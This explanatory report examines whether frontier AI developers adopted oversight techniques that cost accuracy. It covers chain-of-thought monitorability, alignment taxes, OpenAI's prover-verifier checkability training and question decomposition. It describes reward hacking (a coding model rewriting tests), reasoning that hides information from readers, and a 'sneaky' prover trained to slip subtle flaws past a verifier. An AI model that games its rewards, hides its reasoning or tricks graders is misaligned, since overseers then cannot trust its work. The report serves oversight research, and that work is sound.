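# What became of oversight techniques that cost accuracy at frontier AI developers

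## Accuracy costs, and how adoption can be seen from outside

An oversight technique is a method that helps people, or AI systems they trust, judge or steer what an AI model does. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) have published many of these techniques. For some, they also reported or expected lower accuracy, meaning that the model that was easier to oversee solved fewer problems than it would have without the constraint on its training. It is hard to find out whether a company uses such a technique in the models it sells, because companies publish little about how they train their models, and most of the available information comes from the companies themselves.

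### Why training for results makes a model harder to oversee

A language model starts as a network that predicts text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In outcome-based training, the score depends only on the final result, such as whether an answer matches the key or code passes its tests.

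Many current models write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, while working towards an answer. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its o3 and o4-mini models to reason at length before they answer, according to their system card, the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model. The extra text helps the model with harder problems and gives an overseer something to read.

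Reading the chain of thought matters because scores are imperfect measures of what designers want. Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model that earns reward whenever the tests pass may learn to rewrite the tests. Someone who sees only the passing result will miss this, but the plan may be written out in the chain of thought.

That works only if the stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may have already settled on an answer and written the text to justify it. The text may give the network room for computation that the words don't describe. Or the model may hide information in word choice and word order, where a human reader won't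 see it. No single test catches all three.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow an output and spot its errors. A model can have legibility without faithfulness, since a proof can be easy to check whatever process produced it, and it can also have faithfulness without legibility. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares legibility to the written opinions we ask of courts, which let others see the grounds of a decision and object to them. In its experiments, done at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems, training on correctness alone made a model's solutions harder for people to check under time pressure. So a developer who trains only for results can't assume that outputs will stay as legible as they were.

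### What the lost accuracy can buy

The accuracy cost of a technique is a subtraction:

accuracy cost = score of the unconstrained model − score of the constrained model

Both models have to start from the same base model and use the same amount of compute, or the difference could come from a better starting point or a longer training run. The unconstrained model is the one the developer trained only for the best result.

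Take some made-up numbers. Out of 1,000 questions, the unconstrained model gets 900 right and the constrained one 840, an accuracy cost of 6 percentage points. On a leaderboard the constrained model is plainly worse. But suppose that a person reviews each answer before anyone acts on it, and that reviewers catch 30% of the errors in the unconstrained model's hard-to-follow solutions and 75% of those in the legible ones. Then 70 wrong answers slip through from the more accurate model and 40 from the less accurate one. The constrained model comes out ahead as soon as reviewers catch more than about 56% of its errors. (The sum leaves out the correct answers that reviewers wrongly reject, and the reviewers' wages.)

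This basic case for accepting lower accuracy has an obvious weakness. If the developer could raise the unconstrained model to 970 right answers, even the poor reviewers would let only 21 errors through, and the legible model would again do worse. On tasks where accuracy is already high and still rising, improving it further can look like the better choice. The case for legibility is stronger where nobody has an answer key, or where people worry that a model might produce errors meant to escape notice. Unfortunately, the accuracy loss is also hard to measure there, because measuring it takes an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues worked with known answers and described this as the easier case. Published accuracy losses therefore tend to come from tasks where people need oversight least, and it's not clear how well they predict the loss elsewhere.

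### Leike's three taxes

A loss of accuracy is one form of alignment tax (or safety tax), which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into three types in a 2022 post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is the capability a model loses by being aligned. Leike preferred to express it as the percentage of extra compute the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned model's performance. A model that always has to generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. (The post also gives 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but the figure should be 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.) A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, including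 researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5 to 20% of what its predecessor GPT-3 had cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds. The alignment pipeline for GPT-3 took about nine months, which OpenAI had cut to about three by the time of the post by reusing data and code.

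Two more specific terms also recur in the literature. The legibility tax is the accuracy lost when a developer trains a model to give solutions that are easy to check, and the monitorability tax is the performance or compute a developer gives up to keep a model's misbehaviour detectable from its reasoning and actions.

The measured cost of a technique depends on the baseline. Leike compared the aligned model with the pretrained one, and on that comparison the alignment tax can be negative. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, for example. The accuracy cost above uses a stricter baseline, the same model after training purely for results. A technique can show no loss against the first baseline but a large one against the second. The checkability training that Kirchner and colleagues tried gave different results against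 the two baselines, since its accuracy landed between that of the starting model and that of the model they had trained on correctness alone.

Leike expected taxes to hinder adoption. Customers who reach a model over an API can switch easily, and he thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was adopted less, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. Davies and Bearman describe the same pressure as a coordination problem: most frontier developers seem to regard monitorable reasoning as important, but each may hesitate to accept a tax for it without assurance that its competitors will do the same. Leike thought that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be tolerable for AI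 systems that do alignment research, which don't compete for customers.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways out of this bind. One is to get companies to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination between them, and the other is to do research that makes the tax smaller. A technique may disappear because of its tax, as Leike's argument predicts, but it may also have failed on harder tasks, been replaced by a cheaper method, or lost the team that worked on it. Evidence that a developer didn't adopt a technique therefore doesn't show that the loss of accuracy was the reason. The best evidence for that is usually the developer's own explanation.

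### Four levels of evidence

Adoption means using a technique in a production pipeline, the training, checking and serving steps behind a model that a company releases or uses internally. Public evidence of adoption falls into four levels, from strongest to weakest.

1. The developer states that it uses the technique in a released model. This is about as good as it gets from outside. It still says little about extent, because a reward for readable text, say, could apply in one training stage and carry very little weight. It also covers only the model that the developer names, and the next model may be different.
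2. Credible press reports use. Journalists with sources inside a company can bring out things that the company would rather keep private, so this level can catch adoption that official documents omit. But sources get technical details wrong, companies often decline to confirm, and readers can't inspect what the reporter saw.
3. The developer reports continued research only. Later papers show that somebody at the company still finds the idea worth working on. They don't show that it reached a product. This is an easy mistake to make, because researchers at these companies often experiment on relatives of commercial models: Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and it doesn't follow that any GPT-4 that customers used had gone through checkability training.
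4. There is no later public mention. All this establishes is that a search of certain documents, up to a certain date, found nothing. The developer may have dropped the technique, or may use it quietly, or under another name, or as a small part of some larger method.

A developer can also state that it does not use a technique. Such a statement should count as much as a statement that it does, and far more than silence.

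### How much silence is worth

Developers don't normally describe their training, so their silence about a technique is not strong evidence that they don't use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, 34 of which concern the data, compute and methods used to build a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of those 34. Only about half of the 13 companies disclosed the stages of training and the learning objective of each stage, fewer than in earlier editions. A company could probably satisfy both of these indicators without listing every term in a reward.

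The average score on the same index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but this probably overstates the decline. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, and 7 companies submitted their own reports, down from 14. The researchers had to compile the records for Anthropic and xAI from public sources. The low level matters more here than the trend, and it doesn't depend on comparing the two years.

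Commercial secrecy is much of the reason adoption is hard to see from outside. Davies and Bearman expect developers to be much less willing to reveal facts about their training set-up than measurements of the finished model, because the set-up is so commercially sensitive. They rated 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on whether an outsider could verify them. Two of the lowest ratings went to the facts most relevant to adoption: how far training put pressure on the chain of thought, and whether the developer had trained for monitorability. The ratings are their own judgement, checked by about ten outside researchers, but these two probably couldn't be much higher. Observing the released model doesn't solve the problem either, because a readable chain of thought could come from a reward for readability, from human-written examples, or from a network that learned to write by predicting human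 text.

A developer's silence about a technique is some evidence that it doesn't use it. Silence multiplies the odds of use by the probability of silence if the developer uses the technique, divided by the probability of silence if it doesn't. If a company would publicly mention three in ten of the techniques it uses, and never mentions one it doesn't use, silence multiplies the odds by 0.7, which lowers a 50% estimate to about 41%. The shift is larger for a technique that the company would have liked to take credit for. This is often true of safety measures, since 8 of the 13 companies in the index disclosed a list of the safeguards they had added after pretraining. Silence about a well-known oversight technique should therefore lower our estimate more than silence about a data filter would.

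### Where the evidence turns up

System cards and model cards mostly cover evaluations and safeguards. Technical reports describe architecture, data and training, and are the most likely place to find a reward term. Safety frameworks describe what a company plans to do when its models reach certain levels of risk. Researchers' posts and interviews are often the only source for a company's reasons, though the researcher may be speaking personally, or from memory after leaving the company.

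A search for oversight techniques that stopped at system cards would presumably miss some evidence. *ES-Trace* (2026) audited what developers of code-generating models disclose about ethical sourcing, and extending its search beyond model cards cut the share of items without any evidence from 55% to 34%. Those percentages won't carry over to oversight techniques, which are a different subject. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation, also found major differences in scope and depth between Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Across 100 model cards, the safety-critical categories were often present in fewer than half. When a document is thin, a technique's absence from it is therefore weaker evidence that the developer doesn't use the technique.

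The date of a search also matters, because developers sometimes publish or update documentation after releasing a model. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 well after the model itself, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, so a search at launch would have found neither. OpenAI has added monitorability results to the system cards of several already released models, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

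Nearly all of this is self-reported. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compiled its *AI Safety Index* (2026) from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The index calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" because of a gap between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies behave. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. So although a safety framework is decent evidence of what a company intended when it published it, it is rather poor evidence of what the company's training code does a year later.

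Davies and Bearman point to an example of outside checking, a pilot risk assessment in which developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal models and their raw chains of thought. An evaluator with this access can test whether the reasoning is readable and whether a monitor can use it. The evaluator would still have to ask the developer, or see the training set-up, to learn what the developer rewarded in training.

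## Checkability training at OpenAI

In July 2024, researchers at OpenAI published a method they called checkability training, which trains a language model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check. It kept solutions to school maths problems easy for people to judge, but raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. The researchers called this shortfall a legibility tax. A year later, press reports about a "universal verifier" at OpenAI raised the possibility that the company had used a similar method to train its main models.

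### What makes a solution checkable

Checkability training is a game between two models. A prover writes a solution to a problem, and a verifier reads both and estimates whether the answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game from a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and three co-authors, who had tried it in toy settings.

The small verifier stands in for a human reader, because a person reviewing a more capable model's work is in much the same position as a small model judging a large one. Using two models also let the researchers vary the gap in capability. They hoped that a solution simple enough for the small model to check would also be simple enough for a person. Nothing guaranteed this, and Kirchner and colleagues called it surprising when it seemed to hold.

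They defined checkability by two conditions, in which x is a problem, z is a solution, and v(x, z) is the verifier's score, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

- **Completeness.** For every problem x, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- **Soundness.** For every problem x, and for any prover from the same model family, an incorrect solution gets a score of 0.

A verifier must meet both the completeness and soundness conditions, because it could satisfy completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. The soundness condition covers only provers of the same size, architecture and training as the one in use, because a developer needs to know whether it can trust the model it has. A verifier that meets this condition could still fail against a stronger model.

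In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) objected that the completeness condition requires the prover to be right about everything, even though correctness and checkability are different properties. A model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the ones it gets right. If the definition combines the two properties, a training method built on it will tend to combine them too.

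Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem connecting the two conditions to the game. If the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then picks its best response to it, the pair is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Intuitively, if some wrong solution could get past the verifier, a prover trying to fool it would use that solution, and the verifier would have done better with a different strategy. But the theorem assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which no real network can, and training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that the trained models meet the conditions. In the experiments, the researchers looked for approximate versions of the conditions: a prover that is usually right, and a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions and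 resists a limited set of attacks.

### The training loop

The prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was a small one. Both had received a little extra training on mathematical text, including human-written proofs, but not the extensive post-training that turns a raw model into a product. The researchers used problems from GSM, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers, and another 100,000 generated with ChatGPT. They gave half to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same problem.

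Training then went in rounds:

1. The researchers sample solutions from the starting prover and keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. They train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it learns to score the correct one higher.
3. They train the prover with reinforcement learning. For each attempt the prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and score well with the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and score well with the verifier.
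4. They add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting weights, and begin again at step 2.

Only the mixture of training data changes from round to round. When a trick fools the verifier in one round, the verifier trains on examples of it, labelled as wrong, in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The helpful and sneaky provers are a single network with two prompts. Under the sneaky prompt, the network is told to include a subtle flaw as a study aid for the user, and is warned of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

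For the verifier's step, the loss on a pair of solutions is

loss = −log σ(V(correct solution) − V(incorrect solution))

where V is the verifier's raw score and σ is a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is close to zero when the correct solution scores far above the incorrect one, and grows when the order is wrong. (A second term keeps the scores centred near zero.)

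The prover's reward is the more important formula, because it determines what the prover gives up. For each problem and role the prover writes a batch of solutions. The researchers subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score, which leaves a relative score s. Then:

- if s is above zero and the solution suits the role, the reward is s;
- if s is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −s;
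- if s is zero or below, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution is correct.

Here is a batch of four solutions with invented scores.

| Solution | Correct? | Relative score s | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| B | no | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | no | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Solution C is correct, so correctness-only training would give it full marks. Here it earns the helpful prover no more than D, which is both wrong and unconvincing. A prover under this reward should learn to abandon any way of solving problems that the small verifier can't check, even when it leads to the right answer. This presumably explains some of the lost accuracy. Sharing a network between the two roles may also contribute. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues thought that training the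 same weights to be sneaky might be the cause.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first, in which a solution that suits its prover's role earns the verifier's score and any other solution earns a fixed penalty. It worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers seem to have quickly settled into different writing styles under this reward, which would let a verifier predict correctness without checking any maths. To test for this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell the two provers' solutions apart. With the correctness-first reward, the model could do so throughout training. With the reward in the table, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to guessing by the last.

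### How small the verifier should be

The verifier had to be much smaller than the prover. The main runs used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went similarly with verifiers that had up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it failed with the smallest and largest verifiers.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover produced nonsense. In one test problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A prover trained against this verifier repeatedly introduced "useful notations", drifted into counting dollars, and answered 385. Perhaps the verifier was too weak to check anything and rewarded text that merely sounded right.

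When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model like itself. A simpler explanation may be that a verifier as capable as the prover puts little pressure on it to simplify. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the main training setting at only one verifier size, so they could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused both failures.

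Within the workable range, the verifiers became more robust. The researchers tested them by training new provers only in the sneaky role, and these generally needed more training steps to fool the verifiers in later rounds. Within the 8,000 steps allowed, they fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute only in the first round, whereas one with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fifth.

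The sneaky solutions also changed between rounds, as shown by two that OpenAI published for a problem about the age of Shawna's father. In the first round, the prover got Shawna's age right but then multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36, an error that is easy to catch. In the third, its solution was based on a misreading of the problem, which made Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in that solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the flaw.

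It is unclear how checkability training would carry over to much stronger models. A developer can make the verifier larger as the prover grows, but it can't make human readers more capable to match. The main evidence that output legible to a small model is also legible to people comes from one pairing of prover and verifier.

### Tests with human readers

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors had to say whether the whole solution was valid, not just whether the final number looked right, and they received no feedback on their judgements. Each saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and the problems whose samples were all correct or all incorrect (about a third in each round), which left 15,983 judgements.

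For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover for correctness alone. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, one after another. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy fell sharply because solutions had begun to hit the length limit.

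The contractors were slower and less accurate when checking solutions from correctness-only training. They made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the paper. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. Reviewers are most likely to see wrong answers on those problems, so an average over all problems may make correctness-only training look better for oversight than it is.

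Checkability training avoided the decline in legibility. Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly, and by the end the solutions were as legible as the starting model's. OpenAI reported that this training raised the model's accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 60% of problems before training and 90% after training for correctness alone, a gain of 30 points. Checkability training keeps half of that gain, so the model ends at about 75%. The legibility tax is then 90% − 75% = 15 percentage points. The comparison is with the correctness-trained model because a developer with an answer key and a reinforcement learning pipeline would otherwise have trained for correctness. There is no tax relative to the untrained model.

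The actual accuracy gap was probably somewhat larger than in the example. Kim and Lee put accuracy at 60% for the checkability-trained prover and 80% for the correctness-only prover. These figures allow a rough recount of the wrong answers that get past a reviewer. Of 1,000 answers, the checkability-trained prover gets 400 wrong and the correctness-only prover 200. If reviewers miss a tenth of the errors in the legible solutions and a fifth in the others, 40 wrong answers get past them in either case. The added legibility then only offsets the lost accuracy in this count, and the checkability-trained prover still solves 200 fewer problems.

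This calculation assumes that missed errors double when total misjudgements do, but OpenAI's "nearly twice" also counts correct solutions that contractors wrongly rejected. The contractors also worked under tight time limits, and people with more time might judge both kinds of solution better, or might benefit more from the legible kind. Still, the calculation helps explain why a company might find these results interesting but leave its training unchanged, since this trade-off between accuracy and legibility gave little practical reason to switch on school maths. Kirchner and colleagues based their case on future models that are better than people at the task, where a reviewer can't check an answer by solving the problem independently.

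The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch over the rounds is much weaker than the other human evidence. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. Kirchner and colleagues called the pilot potentially flawed.

### The researchers' own reservations

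The method requires problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from labels showing which solutions are correct and the prover's reward depends on those labels. Kirchner and colleagues expected the method to be less relevant where such labels are too hard or expensive to collect. They hoped that a model trained for checkability across many subjects with known answers would stay checkable on subjects without them, but they couldn't test this because they used only one dataset.

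The dataset was also easy, and its solutions follow a fairly standard pattern. In harder mathematics or in programming, the shortest solution that a weak reader can follow might be much longer than the one a strong model would write, or no such solution might exist. Nobody can write down the reasons for some judgements. The paper gives the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain how.

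However, the experiment may overstate how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. The prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the verifier, so forcing that text to be simple may have made the prover worse at maths. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model that reasons however it likes to get the answer and a second that translates the result into a proof a reader can check. They also noted that they could have stopped the correctness-only training early, when the model was less accurate but more legible. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop, but a model stopped early would have been a fairer baseline than one trained until its writing became illegible.

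The paper gives another reason, besides accuracy, to prefer a translator. Any training pressure on the chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to keep other things out of it. The paper's discussion of future work therefore recommends against such pressure, although its own experiment applies it directly to the text in which the model reasons. OpenAI later adopted a similar view in its practice with reasoning models.

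Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, tested the translator idea in 2026 with much smaller open models. Their solver, trained only for correctness, scored 57.0% on grade-school maths, and the translator's checkable versions of its solutions scored 56.9%. A prover trained in roughly the original way scored 22.3%. The results show that the accuracy loss can almost vanish. However, Kim and Lee ran no tests with human readers, so they did not show that people can check the translated solutions as easily as those in OpenAI's experiment.

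A translated proof can also be legible without being faithful to the solver's reasoning, so someone worried about what the solver was doing would still need to read the original chain of thought.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The project came out of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company created in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. The prover-verifier paper appeared two months later. It credits the work to the "Superalignment Games team" and marks three of its six authors, Harri Edwards, Leike and Yuri Burda, as having worked on it while at OpenAI. It does not mark the two lead authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yining Chen, or Nat McAleese this way.

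By the time checkability training became public, the group that developed it no longer existed and half of the authors had left OpenAI. The prompt in the paper's appendix is dated 5 February 2024, so at least some of the experiments probably took place while the team was still intact.

The reorganisation and departures could explain whatever happened to the technique next, but so could its loss of accuracy. A technique needs somebody inside the company to argue for it, and this one still needed work on harder datasets, domains without an answer key, and the translator. But the paper's results would have made a product team hesitate even if everyone had stayed. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post contains evidence that would separate the two explanations.

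OpenAI wrote in the post that it expected that "such methodologies will be instrumental" in developing systems whose outputs are correct and verifiable. It called further narrowing the gap between legible and capable models an important goal for alignment research. The post did not announce a plan to use checkability training in ChatGPT or any other product.

The sneaky prover, a by-product of the training, produces flawed solutions on demand. Kirchner and colleagues suggested these might be useful for training critics such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, which are models that point out errors in other models' work.

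### The universal verifier

The idea that the method had resurfaced in a product rests mostly on the name "universal verifier". On 4 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5, the subscription technology news site The Information ran a column by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew entitled "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon". The column starts with a familiar limit of reinforcement learning, that it works best when researchers can check answers quickly.

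The Information had also published a longer account of how GPT-5 came about, "Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5", and other outlets repeated its contents, including The Decoder in *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was relying more and more on reinforcement learning, and especially on a universal verifier that automatically rates the quality of a model's responses, even for subjective work such as creative writing. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI had used the verifier in the model that had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article credits The Information for its account of GPT-5 and names no second source for the verifier, so the two outlets should count as one piece of evidence.

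If the reports are accurate, they are evidence that OpenAI used one model to grade another during training. This practice, model-based grading, is much older and broader than checkability training. The reports don't show that OpenAI adopted the legibility objective, because they describe none of the features that distinguished the 2024 method.

Checkability training depends on a weak verifier. The prover learns to write simply because the verifier can't follow anything more complex. In the 2024 experiments, a verifier as strong as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. The reported description of the universal verifier includes no limit on its ability, and a company that wants accurate grades has good reason to use the strongest grader it can afford.

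There is also no mention of a sneaky prover, or of anything else that trains the verifier to resist convincing errors. The reported system sounds closer to another arrangement that Kirchner and colleagues tried, in which there were no roles and the prover's reward was simply the verifier's score. They called it iterative goodharting, after the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. It made the verifiers more robust to some extent. When contractors judged the solutions, though, their accuracy did not improve significantly across the rounds. (This result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence, but there isn't any better evidence that rewarding a verifier's approval is enough to make solutions legible.)

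Checkability training and the universal verifier solve nearly opposite problems. Checkability training gives up some accuracy in domains where the developer already has the answers, so that people can follow the model's work. The universal verifier, according to press reports, extends reinforcement learning to domains where the developer has no answer key, to make the model better at them.

OpenAI's documents support the narrower reading. The training section of its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning much as OpenAI did for o3 and o4-mini, and mentions neither prover-verifier games nor a reward for legibility. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it scored responses for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and used the score as a reward signal. It also rewarded the reasoning model for admitting that it could not complete an impossible task.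 These rewards are for particular kinds of honesty, and a model could earn them with an answer that is hard to check.

OpenAI used a grading model with web access for one of its tests of factual accuracy. The grader's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 75% of the time, and after inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. This is an evaluation, and the card doesn't state that the same grader supplied rewards. But it fits the pattern of giving the grader more information than an ordinary reader would have, which is the reverse of the 2024 method.

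The problem that soundness was meant to address remains. In the same card, OpenAI warns that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, to cheat or to "trick" fallible graders, even when their internal reasoning shows that they are uncertain. A sneaky prover is a way to find such tricks before the deployed model does. A developer could keep this half of checkability training, the adversarial training of the grader, and drop the requirement that the grader be small. This would make the reward more reliable, perhaps with little loss of accuracy, and outsiders could not tell it from ordinary model-based grading.

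In one respect, OpenAI's released models moved towards what Kirchner and colleagues recommended. GPT-5's reasoning models write an internal chain of thought and then a separate response to the user. This separates the text that finds the answer from the text that people read, which removes the main reason they gave for thinking that legibility had to reduce accuracy. A developer could now train the response to be checkable by a weaker model and leave the reasoning alone. Nothing in the card's training section indicates that OpenAI does so.

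On the scale of evidence set out earlier, model-based grading at OpenAI is supported by credible press reports and, to some extent, by the company's own account of its rewards. Checkability training is supported by a research paper and a blog post, but neither states that OpenAI used it in a released model. There is also no such statement in the press coverage of the universal verifier or the training section of the GPT-5 card. This makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI used the technique, since the company would probably have wanted credit for a flagship model that was easier to check.

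## Question decomposition at OpenAI and Anthropic

Question decomposition splits a hard question into parts small enough for a person to check, then combines the answers. It therefore changes how a model does its work, whereas checkability training changes how the model writes it up. OpenAI tried decomposition on book summaries in 2021, and Anthropic tried it on multiple-choice questions in 2023. In Anthropic's study, the strictest form made the model's stated reasoning more faithful but lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Neither paper reports using the method to answer users' questions in a released model, though Anthropic later used a system closely related to OpenAI's book summariser in production to look for misuse.

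### Iterated amplification

Question decomposition goes back to iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They intended it for tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as designing a city's transit system. Developers often use a proxy for such tasks, such as users' reported satisfaction, which makes reward hacking more likely.

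Call the human expert H and the model in training X. One round of amplification goes like this:

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains X to predict that final answer from the question alone.

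At the start, the model X answers at random, so the human expert H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, X learns to copy those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's choices and takes over most of the work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification and pairs it with a step in which the human, helped by the model, inspects the model as training changes it.

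For the transit system, H might ask which of two designs is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and maintenance splits into categories. An engineer can check an estimate for one category of maintenance, though nobody can judge the whole design at a glance. H makes value judgements, such as how much risk to accept, when combining the answers.

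In the much more modest 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems and replaced the human with a hand-written program. One problem was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied many times. This can be split into two smaller problems by finding where the item is after half the shuffles, then applying the other half from there. Amplification learned the five problems almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But as the researchers acknowledged, the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

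Errors also build up, because an answer that depends on several subanswers needs all of them to be right. If X gets each of three subquestions right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, H gets three correct subanswers only about 94% of the time.

Amplification is limited as an oversight technique because a person can check the answers that X learns from, but not how the trained X reaches its own. After training, X answers questions alone, without the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues expected that X might solve a task in a completely different way from the human who split it up, and they thought this flexibility was important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be inefficient. The later projects at OpenAI and Anthropic kept the decomposition when the model answered, which leaves a record that a person can read.

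### Summarising books in pieces

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented book summarisation as a test of alignment techniques that could scale to tasks that are impractical for people to supervise. Whole-book summaries are a good stand-in for such tasks because OpenAI's labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it.

The method, which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe in full, works upwards from the text:

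1. A fixed program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
2. The model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many summaries of earlier passages as will fit.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries and the model summarises the result, which leaves about 20 longer summaries.
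4. The model keeps summarising summaries, up to eight at a time, until there is one for the whole book. This usually takes two more rounds.

OpenAI trained the model on example summaries written by labellers and on their comparisons of pairs of the model's attempts. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the first level, that text was a set of summaries, so a labeller could work quickly without having read the book.

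OpenAI tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for it to have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated errors.

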